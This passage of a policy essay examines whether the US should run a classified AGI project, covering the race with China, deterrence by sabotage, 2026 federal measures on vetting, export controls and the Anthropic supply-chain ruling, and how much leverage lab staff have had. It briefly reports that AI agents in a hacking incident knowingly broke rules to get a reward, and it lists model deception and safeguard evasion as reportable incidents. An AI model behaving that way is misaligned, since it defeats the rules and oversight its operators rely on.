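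The merger only helps if the United States still has its lead when the project needs it. Forethought expects the pooled computing power to speed up American work, but a larger bureaucracy and less competition could slow it down. China might also centralise, and do it more efficiently, or try to interfere, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips. Pausing might also be harder politically, because officials who had persuaded Congress to fund the project in order to beat China would struggle to explain why it had stopped.

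Several labs could also pause together without merging. Forethought suggests one way to do this, a central body that would have to approve any lab's attempt to train a significantly more capable system. Aschenbrenner's doubts about regulation may be right for ordinary rules, but an approval body with good technical staff needn't be slower than the leadership of a trillion-dollar government project. He also admits he isn't confident that such a project would be competent.

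A merged project would also lose some checks that exist now. Rival labs have a commercial reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research in order to appear more responsible. Forethought calls this a race to the top and doesn't claim to know whether it outweighs the usual race to the bottom.

Outside researchers provide another check. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, published its own investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved in a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites that investigation and OpenAI's own report as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get a reward. In a classified project, the investigators would have needed clearances and permission to publish, and other scientists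 might never have seen the findings.

It isn't obvious what would replace these checks. The project could invite cleared auditors, set up a separate team to attack its own systems, or give congressional committees technical staff. Forethought also proposes giving auditors and employees from several teams access to the project's most powerful tools for AI research, so that no small group has better ones. These measures would all help, but the project could withdraw an auditor's access, whereas a competitor doesn't need permission to expose a fault and may win customers by doing so.

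Today's checks are incomplete because outsiders see the dangerous work late. Forethought notes that labs use their best models internally for months before releasing them. But a merged, classified project would have to rely more on its own researchers to notice that something had gone wrong and say so.

### The race with China

1. The first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage.
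2. China is trying to build it first.
3. A national project would be faster than the private labs.
4. So the United States should start one.

The congressional commission relied heavily on the second premise and gave little evidence for it. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The commission's 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always where it recommends that the United States race. Critics also pointed to China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan set a target of one trillion yuan for the industry, which looks more like industrial policy than a bid for superintelligence.

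An old public document is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately want in 2026, though. The lack of evidence in the commission's report matters more, because the commission had every reason to publish any it could. Still, the commission might have had secret intelligence, or China might have changed course after the report came out.

In the most recent assessment, from October 2026, Rendall and colleagues judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They aren't neutral, since they are arguing against a race and two of them had already written a paper on the same side. Academics also couldn't rule out a secret programme. But nearly two years after the commission's report, the claim that China is racing to superintelligence is still seriously disputed.

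It's easier to show that China could race. Chessen, a RAND fellow and former diplomat, and Martell, formerly the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, note in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that China planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035. They add that it was increasing power generation five times as fast as the United States and could make up for American limits on chip exports by using older chips in large numbers. If China isn't racing but could start quickly, an American project meant to beat it might prompt it to start.

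#### What a race might provoke

Katzke and Futerman accept the race argument's assumptions but argue that they lead to a different conclusion. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know this and care most about survival, then China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished.

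Better security wouldn't solve the problem. The United States gains little if China can steal the work and keep up, but China has more reason to attack if it can't. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China could fail to understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The United States could hide its progress, which is unlikely because the project would need so much power and so many chips. Or China could think it had a good enough chance of winning, which implies a close race with no spare time for safety.

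They also warn that an advantage that large would probably require AI to improve very quickly, which is when developers are most likely to lose control of it. They add that whoever controlled a weapon that could defeat foreign armies could use it at home, so winning the race might not protect democracy.

Can two rivals avoid this? That depends on what each thinks it would gain by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustration, each gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The order of the figures in their table is ambiguous, and this is the reading that fits their definition.)

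Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* points on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is more than one in nine, so a country would need only a little trust. If racing while the rival held back were worth 9 points instead of 2, *p* would have to be above one half. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better however much the country trusted its rival. That case is a prisoner's dilemma, and supporters of a race believe they are in roughly this situation.

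The numbers are invented, so they can't settle who is right, but they show that the disagreement is about the value of racing alone. People who think the United States could win safely will rate it highly, while people who expect war, loss of control or a coup will rate it low. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

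Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to rely more on threats than on trust. They picture the commission's project as a compound in the American desert that is easy to see from a satellite and full of top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals. China would act before the project succeeded. It could start with spying and move on to covert sabotage, using hackers or insiders to spoil a training run without anyone noticing. It could then openly attack the cooling or power supply, and eventually bomb the data centres. Putting them underground could make construction three to five times longer and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

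*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff in which each power holds back from a bid for dominance because it expects the others to wreck the attempt. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It argues that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers and could be fairly stable if each side made its threats clear.

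Better security could make this kind of deterrence more dangerous. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left. A cleared project would aim for that level of protection. They also think that deterrence would probably slow AI development without stopping it.

There are decent replies to all this. Rendall and colleagues, who take the danger of war seriously, doubt that a country would lightly attack a nuclear power over a technology that many politicians still regard as science fiction. Besides, an attempt to dominate is provocative whoever makes it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that large companies are already paying for several "AI Manhattan Projects". If a private lab got close to superintelligence, China would have much the same reason to sabotage it. An official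 programme would probably look more threatening because it would announce the government's intentions, but keeping the government out wouldn't remove the danger.

Restraint by one side isn't safe either. Katzke and Futerman themselves say a country should race if it is confident that its rival will. They think inspectors could verify an agreement, because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI work. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail, because nobody has a way to check compliance and armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid. Whoever is right about today's methods, secrecy would make verification harder, because the security measures that kept spies out of a classified project would also keep out anyone trying to confirm that it had stopped.

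#### An Apollo programme instead

Chessen and Martell reject the first premise. They think AGI will be more like electricity than a bomb, with thousands of uses, and they consider the idea of a "wonder weapon" a dangerous holdover from the Manhattan Project. On this view, the country that uses AI most widely wins, so inventing AGI first matters less than the commission supposed.

They propose a programme modelled on Apollo, which was public and civilian-led. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each took about 0.4% of national output a year, or roughly $100 billion today, so openness wouldn't have to mean a smaller effort. The programme would have seven aims:

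- spreading AI through the economy, with training and help for small businesses
- practical uses in areas such as education, health care and cyber defence
- research into methods that companies neglect
- research on safety and security, including protection against theft
- a national store of data
- more electricity, especially from nuclear power
- diplomacy to avoid a dangerous escalation with China

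Chessen and Martell worry a great deal that a secret military AGI project could erode public trust in AI. They compare AI to nuclear power, which they say has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but lost public support, partly because people associated it with weapons.

The proposal for an open programme is attractive if its proponents are right about the technology. But if superintelligence turns out to be a decisive weapon, spreading AI through schools and small businesses won't stop a rival from getting the weapon first, and an open programme might help the rival. Apollo was also part of a contest with the Soviet Union, and its technology had military uses. Chinese officials would judge an American AGI programme by what it could do as well as by what Washington called it, though a public programme would be easier for them to inspect.

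### Which arguments need cleared staff

Only the espionage argument directly requires clearances for researchers. It applies to anyone who can copy the weights or knows the methods behind them. Guards and locked rooms wouldn't be enough, because a researcher with legitimate access could still steal either.

The chain-of-command argument requires elected officials to have legal authority over how anyone uses the system. Some overseers would need clearances to read military secrets, and so would engineers who adapted the system for weapons. Officials could have that authority without requiring clearances for researchers who improve the underlying model. The danger of a coup is a reason to let more people see the work, including people the project's leaders didn't choose.

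Safety depends mainly on whether someone can learn in time that a pause is needed and has the power to order it. Clearances might help an auditor get into a secret project, but the auditor would need them only because the project is secret.

The race with China is an argument both for and against vetting staff. A lead is worth little if China can steal it, but vetting delays new staff, and if Hendrycks and colleagues are right about how many top researchers are Chinese nationals, a strict citizenship rule would exclude a large part of the team the project needs. An Apollo-style programme would avoid most of these problems by requiring clearances mainly for people who test for national security threats or protect the most valuable models.

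Someone could support clearances without wanting the government to run AGI research, or want the government to run it while leaving most researchers uncleared. Under the espionage argument, the number of people who need clearances depends on what the project is trying to protect. If it is mainly protecting the weights, only the small team guarding them and the people who use them directly would need the strictest vetting. Nearly all research staff would need clearances if most of the advantage lies in ideas they carry in their heads.

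## How far has the US government moved towards such a project?

By late November 2026 the US government hadn't announced anything like the commission's AGI programme. Companies still direct frontier research, and no public rule requires their researchers in general to hold clearances. But the government has taken several steps that a cleared project would also need. It has offered to help vet lab staff, briefly caused a lab to cut its foreign employees off from two models, kept its plans for testing models private, and blacklisted a lab for limiting what the military could do with its product.

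Most of these measures apply to companies and affect staff only through their employer. The effects on staff can still be large, because a lab under government pressure is less able to give its employees what they ask for.

### Vetting

The main document on vetting is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies by early October to help secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence about threats and protecting data centres.

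No lab has to take part, but "willing" describes companies, so a researcher who objects to the checks might still face them if their employer agrees. The memorandum doesn't specify what the checks would cover or how anyone could appeal. It comes closest to the second vetting option that Mitch and colleagues described, in which the government investigates people without granting them clearances.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests how labs could use such help. Most employees would need only a check of their status and a search of official lists. People who query unreleased models, or test them for knowledge of biological weapons or hacking, would answer questions about their travel, foreign contacts and business ties. The few who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation, followed by continuous vetting.

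That would spare most of the workforce, a big advantage over clearing everyone. It would also concentrate scrutiny on the people who test for dangerous capabilities, who are among the most likely to discover something worth raising an alarm about. I don't think this makes it a bad idea, since those people do handle sensitive material, but a lab that adopted it would want some way to show that a tester hadn't lost access for reporting bad results.

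California law currently gives employees some protection when an employer hires an outside firm to investigate their background. The employer must disclose what the inquiry covers, get written permission, and let the person ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a job candidate shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security proposes that the government keep the sensitive findings and give the lab only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the state's procedures for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs.

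Both fixes would help catch spies, but they would also prevent a researcher who lost access, and perhaps the researcher's manager, from finding out why. Requiring the findings to go to an independent reviewer would solve much of this problem, but the memorandum has no such rule.

The memorandum also orders work on an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", made up of AI specialists outside government who would help with national security problems when needed. It directs agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to bring in more technical staff. Either measure could slightly reduce the government's dependence on lab employees. But a reserve of occasional advisers couldn't replace a frontier research team, and the memorandum gives no target for the reserve's size.

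#### The insider-threat provisions

Congress has considered going further in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, promoted a bipartisan provision that would require AI companies with government contracts to report potential insider threats. According to Fox, he mentioned Chinese nationals working in American labs.

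A reporting duty could affect more people than vetting does, because managers would have to keep watching for threats after hiring someone. Its effect would depend heavily on what counts as a threat. A researcher who copies confidential safety results to a personal device might be a spy or might be preparing to warn somebody, and a nervous company would have good reason to report the researcher in either case.

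A separate U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), shows how narrowly a law could define insider threats. The bill, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June, mentions them only as a means by which a foreign adversary might obtain sensitive information, systems or intellectual property. Someone who alarmed their employer without helping a foreign adversary wouldn't fit that description. The same list of "covered incidents" includes deceptive behaviour by a model, evasion of safeguards, and automated research towards increasingly powerful AI, if the company hadn't already told the Pentagon about them. Safety researchers worry about these things, so a similar law could also give their warnings an official category.

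In the U.S. House of Representatives, Representative Jackson of Texas offered *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), under which the Pentagon would publish guidance on vetting, monitoring and insider threats for its AI contractors. The amendment explicitly states that contractors would not have to follow the guidance.

Banks's provision, which would place a reporting duty on AI contractors, is still a proposal because it depends on a bill that Congress hasn't finished. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) compared a bill that the full House had passed with one that had cleared only a Senate committee. Negotiators were working on a joint version in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. By then the Democrats had won control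 of both chambers, starting in January, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain.

### Access

The government came closest to deciding who could work on a frontier model when it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it would need a licence to provide Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. It also barred its own foreign employees from accessing them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after about two weeks of negotiation.

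The legal basis is the "deemed export" rule, under which showing controlled technology to a foreign person in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Chip makers and defence contractors have worked under the rule for decades, usually by limiting foreign staff to certain rooms and files. The Anthropic letter was much more disruptive because it covered whole models that people across the company used.

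A cleared project would also exclude most foreign staff, but the letter worked differently from a clearance. The employees lost access as a group because of a dispute between their employer and a government department, and nobody investigated them or weighed their circumstances. The letter took effect at once, while clearance cases can take months.

A similar order could affect many people. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. Some of them will since have become citizens or permanent residents, whom export law doesn't treat as foreign persons, so an order would affect well under 70%. But losing even a third of a research team overnight would seriously harm most labs.

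Such an order might reduce staff leverage by making foreign employees more cautious, if they thought their access depended on the government's goodwill towards the company. But it would at first make the remaining staff harder to replace, as a clearance requirement would.

The controls applied only to those two models, and their withdrawal doesn't prevent the department from imposing similar ones on another lab. Officials had earlier suggested an industry-wide rule barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether, according to a report in The Information cited by Just Security. They left the idea out of an executive order that Trump issued in June, mostly because companies objected, and have dropped it for now.

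Licences would be a slow alternative. Each application covers one person, who has to stay away from the controlled work until the department decides. Chinese nationals would have the most difficulty, since the rules for military technology include a policy of denying them licences. Just Security suggests that a lab could confine this problem to a small number of jobs, such as testing whether a model can help design weapons. That seems right if the government controls particular outputs, but if it controls access to the model itself, as it did in June, nearly every technical job at a lab could need a licence.

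### Secrecy

The government hasn't classified frontier research at the labs. The new secrecy mostly concerns how models are tested before release, which Executive Order 14409 and its accompanying framework address. The White House has asked labs to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before releasing them. It discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for judging the models' cybersecurity risks but, according to Semafor, doesn't plan to publish the details.

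Safety advocates objected to this. Semafor's columnist agreed that secret tests don't inspire confidence, but he thought the rigorous method that critics suspected the government of hiding doesn't exist yet. In his view, the tests mainly give officials early notice of what a model can do. Early notice of a new hacking ability is useful for both attack and defence, so it's understandable that officials want to keep the results private.

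The secrecy still matters for staff. Someone at a lab who thinks a model is too dangerous to release would want to know what the government tested and what it would have counted as a failure. If the standard isn't published, they can't easily argue that their employer is about to violate it. A manager could also reassure a worried team by saying that the government had assessed the model, and the team would have trouble judging how much weight to give that assessment.

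Thirty days before release is also rather late, because labs use their best models internally for months. Staff could notice trouble during that time, before any federal tester saw the model. The framework therefore leaves most of the early warning to employees, and unlike a classified project, it doesn't put the research itself under secrecy law.

Other measures could extend secrecy. Under NSPM-11, a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" was due by early September. The memorandum also called for a plan to build high-security AI computing centres. A classified AGI project would need these, but agencies also need them for ordinary intelligence work.

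A second proposed amendment to the defence bill, from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), comes much closer to Manhattan Project-style secrecy about ideas. It would have the Pentagon plan how to limit the spread of AGI and similar systems, and consider borrowing from the Energy Department's handling of Restricted Data, the legal category for information about nuclear weapons. Such information is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, whoever employs them. If Congress applied the same rule to AI, a researcher with no clearance and no government contract could be legally barred from publishing an idea they had at home. The amendment would require only a plan, and it might never become law.

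Congress may learn less about contractors' government work from now on. In the autumn Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about that work and to coordinate their answers with it, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. Labs that sell to the government are contractors, so if a worried employee prompted a congressional committee to question their lab, the White House would hear about it before the committee got an answer.

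### Control

The most serious dispute between the government and an AI lab in 2026 was over who decides how the military may use a model. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier lab to put its models, called Claude, on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

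National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that, after the talks failed, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and told contractors not to use them in Pentagon work. The dispute also prompted letters from lab staff.

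The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic went to two courts, and it got opposite results. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled for the company. The law in that case defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the judge found that openly enforcing limits in a contract didn't qualify. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

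On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority decided that this counted as manipulation even without a bad motive. They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might fail when needed. They rejected the claim of retaliation, reasoning that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

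Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and that contractors would now have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* also reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, was pleased that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command".

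I find Henderson's reading of what Congress intended more natural, but the majority's reading is in force. In October, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advised contractors to keep treating the ban as active, even though a court in California had permanently blocked the designation. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the D.C. Circuit's ruling, and the designation stood while that challenge was pending.

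#### What the ruling means for employees

The ruling doesn't order any employee to do anything, and researchers at Anthropic can still refuse a task or resign. But their employer now risks more by siding with them. If a lab's staff persuaded its managers to forbid some military use, the managers might once have expected to lose a contract at worst. They now have to consider that the Pentagon could also stop its other suppliers from using the lab's product in defence work.

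The legal reasoning is also uncomfortable for people who do safety training, because the court treated a version of their normal work, teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, as manipulation of the product. This matters when a government customer objects to the refusals, since the company's lawyers may then want a say in what the safety team trains the model to do.

#### The rule against switching a system off

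NSPM-11 turned part of the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, to the extent the law allows. An agency can grant itself an exception for up to a year where national security requires it.

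Under the rule, staff who discovered after delivery that the military was using a model for something they found abhorrent couldn't have the company turn it off. The rule also applies to repairs, at least as written, so an engineer who found a dangerous flaw in a deployed model might need the government's approval before fixing it. There is a reasonable case for the rule, since soldiers shouldn't have to wonder whether a supplier will disable their equipment in the middle of an operation, and the government already expects roughly the same of suppliers of other weapons.

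Staff can still refuse to build the next model, and Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* helps show how much leverage that might give them. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, writes that the government depends on a technology it "cannot replicate". By Sharp's account of power, this dependence gives the people who make the technology considerable leverage. But Nguyen adds that the memorandum has agencies quickly bring in several competing suppliers so that no single company becomes indispensable. The Pentagon had already turned to other suppliers after its break with Anthropic.

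A refusal at one lab probably wouldn't stop the government from getting a good model. Refusals at several labs at once might, but they would take much more coordination. With a single national project, the government would have no other lab to turn to if the project's staff refused. This would give the staff more leverage, provided they could organise at all under the project's secrecy rules.

Nguyen also points out that the memorandum doesn't specify whether the labs, the courts, Congress, or the president's lawyers set the limits on military use. He thinks Congress should. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than the White House admits, but asks what the country gains by losing a leading lab's talent and technology.

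### Ownership

The government owns none of the leading labs, and its official policy is to buy what they make. NSPM-11 tells agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI and allows them to develop their own when security or other reasons rule out commercial products. That exception could in principle cover a government AGI, but the memorandum doesn't mention one.

It does mention the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for using AI in science. The department is to use the programme to apply AI to national security, partly with private companies. Harris and Harris thought the Energy Department was the most likely home for a superintelligence project, so the programme might be a starting point for one. For now, applying AI to security problems is much easier than building AGI and requires far fewer frontier lab staff.

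Buying computers would be a more substantial step. The administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. It sought the money through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. The top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel said in the autumn that Congress had run out of time for that. If a later Congress provided the money, the government would own enough computing power for a frontier project, but it would still have to persuade people to work on the project.

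#### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September the heads of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that they committed to policing their own work and that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The government can't enforce the accord, which makes it nearly the opposite of a takeover. If anything, it shows that the White House still expects company managers to run the labs and take responsibility for what happens there.

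A few days later, on 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. (Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI generally.) It is a task force that will write a report, although its name suggests a government AGI project and Trump had said he would model it on the Space Force, a branch of the military. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it won't function as an AI research laboratory.

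The force has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government's role should be, so its report could still matter. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, the force's charter also covers how the government hears about breaches, hacks and other incidents, and how it could respond better under its existing powers. Staff who want a route for reporting danger might benefit from this, although the charter as described covers incidents and doesn't mention employees.

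The choice of leaders is a weak sign that the government might want more control. An intelligence chief leads the force, and his colleagues include Michael and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office that was told in NSPM-11 to start work on the reserve of AI specialists. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", which is similar to Commissioner Kuiken's argument for a Manhattan Project. But the force has to talk to consumers and religious groups as well as AI companies, which would be unusual for the start of a secret programme. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff and should finish around the start of February 2027.

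#### Stakes and nationalisation

Officials have said little about the government owning the labs. Asked about taking equity stakes in AI companies, Trump said "I might". Michael said of government ownership, "I hope not". Neither remark is a policy, and the two men may not disagree much, since the government could buy 10% of a company and leave its managers in charge.

A small government stake wouldn't create a cleared project, but it might make officials less sympathetic to staff who wanted to delay a profitable model, because the government would share the loss. It could also help the government demand a board seat later.

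Some people support full nationalisation because they want to beat China, but the journalist Spencer Ackerman has made a case for it from the left. This matters for staff because public ownership and military secrecy are separate choices. A government could own a lab and run it openly as a civilian body, with unions, published research and no clearances for most employees. Its staff might have as much leverage as they do now, or more. People who support nationalisation for democratic reasons should therefore ask who would be allowed to see the work as well as who would own it.

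### What exists and what doesn't

The table sorts the features of a cleared project by their position in late November 2026.

| Feature | Position |
|---|---|
| Government vetting of lab staff | Exists as an offer to willing companies |
| Duty to report insider threats | Proposed for government AI contractors; Congress undecided |
| Clearances for frontier researchers in general | No public requirement |
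| Limits on foreign staff | Applied to two models and withdrawn; an industry-wide ban considered and dropped |
| Secrecy | Exists for the details of pre-release testing; proposals for AGI secrecy at the planning stage |
| Control over systems the military uses | Exists as policy, with one supplier already excluded |
| Government direction of research | Absent; the new task force won't run a laboratory |
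| Government-owned computing for AI | Requested, without funding from Congress |
| Government ownership of labs | Absent; Trump open to equity stakes, Michael opposed to ownership |

Government direction of the research is the most important part of the definition of a cleared project that is still unmet. Officials have shown little public interest in directing the research, and they may not need to if they can get the models they want by buying them and punishing suppliers who set conditions. A secret programme could exist, though Katzke and Futerman's doubts about whether one could be hidden apply here too.

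The existing measures are also easier to reverse than a project would be. The Commerce Department dropped its controls in 18 days, a higher court could overturn the Anthropic ruling, and a new president could withdraw the memorandum. Researchers who had moved to a remote site and signed lifelong secrecy agreements couldn't regain their old position so easily.

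## How much leverage have AI lab staff had so far?

AI researchers have changed their employers' plans a few times, but most of their gains were partial or temporary. Their biggest victory was getting a chief executive reinstated. Winning something that managers also want doesn't show that staff could have stopped those managers from doing something else. The best tests of their independent leverage are the cases in which they opposed management.

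Even in those cases, it's hard to know why managers gave way. A company that drops a contract after a petition may be responding to its staff, its customers or the press. Timing helps a little, since a protest can't have caused a concession that came before it.

### When staff opposed management

#### Project Maven

Staff had their best-known success in 2018, over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to help analysts interpret drone footage. Google won its contract in September 2017 and, according to The Intercept (2018), tried to hide its role behind a contractor in Virginia. Journalists revealed Google's role in March 2018. In April, about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel Google's work on Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology" (quoted in Software Ethics Casebook).

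The signatories were a small minority of Google's tens of thousands of employees. About a dozen people resigned. One told Gizmodo (2018) that they had become less and less impressed with how the company was listening to people's concerns. In Hirschman's terms, this person tried voice first and chose exit when voice seemed to be failing.

On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company wouldn't renew the contract. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) attributes the decision to the internal protest. That is probably right, because Google had a financial incentive to continue. The contract was worth only $9 million, but Google expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Managers also faced outside pressure, including months of bad publicity and a letter from more than 700 academics, whose students Google presumably wanted to hire.

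The staff got less than they had asked for. Google kept working on Maven until the contract ended in March 2019, and it didn't rule out other military AI contracts. It did publish principles pledging not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. But *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the Pentagon's drone work.

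Google removed the pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). In 2026 it agreed to let the military use its models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", despite a letter that about 1,000 employees eventually signed. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google learned from the episode and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. If that account is right, the first protest succeeded partly because staff could easily find each other, and Google then made that harder.

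#### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In May 2024 it became public that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Altman apologised. OpenAI said it wouldn't take back anyone's earned equity, and it released most former employees from the promise.

This was a real concession, and the people who did most to bring it about had already left OpenAI. They could no longer threaten to strike or quit, so they could only embarrass the company. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to settle the matter quickly, because it was trying to recruit and keep researchers who would one day have to sign the same paperwork. It isn't possible to say how much of the pressure came from former employees, current ones or the press.

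The "right to warn" letter came out in June, after OpenAI had backed down, so it can't have caused that concession. The 13 signatories were current and former employees, and six were anonymous, according to The Hill. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Robins-Early's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks*. They wanted protection from retaliation, and asked AI companies not to make agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to support a culture of open criticism. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* notes that OpenAI had recently dissolved one of its best-known safety teams.

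The letter's thirteen signatories, some of whom had already left, could hardly have slowed OpenAI by refusing to work. Their influence depended on what they knew and whether they were free to talk about it. The letter drew public attention to the problem, but its effect on company practice is hard to trace.

#### The Pentagon's terms

Staff at Google and OpenAI tried to coordinate across companies in February 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", they urged their own leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the same demands (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*).

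They also wanted staff at each company to know what staff at the other thought. They believed the Pentagon was using each company's fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). The letter could help staff learn each other's views even if managers ignored it.

The open letter had 176 signatories from Google and 47 from OpenAI on Friday 27 February, according to Lee (2026). By the next day it had 573 and 93, according to Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), and the total eventually reached nearly 900. The next-day figures were about 0.3% of Google's roughly 187,000 employees and about 2% of OpenAI's, if OpenAI had around 4,500 at the time. These percentages probably understate support among the people who matter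 most, since most of Google's employees don't build frontier models.

More than 100 Google AI employees wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same limits that Anthropic had set, according to The Decoder. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* describes another campaign urging Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's terms and to tell workers more about their contracts with immigration agencies.

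OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon that same Friday, hours after an all-staff meeting (Goldman 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*). Altman defended the decision on X over the weekend but admitted that the "optics don't look good" (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). By Tuesday he had told staff in a memo that the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and that OpenAI was renegotiating it.

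*Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) describes new terms under which the Pentagon couldn't intentionally use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially purchased data such as phone locations. Its intelligence agencies couldn't use the service without a separate change to the contract. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the surveillance language was a significant improvement but noted that it didn't address autonomous weapons. Other legal experts questioned whether anyone could enforce the restrictions. Some employees wanted independent lawyers to read the full contract and tell concerned staff what was in it, which suggests they didn't trust a summary from management.

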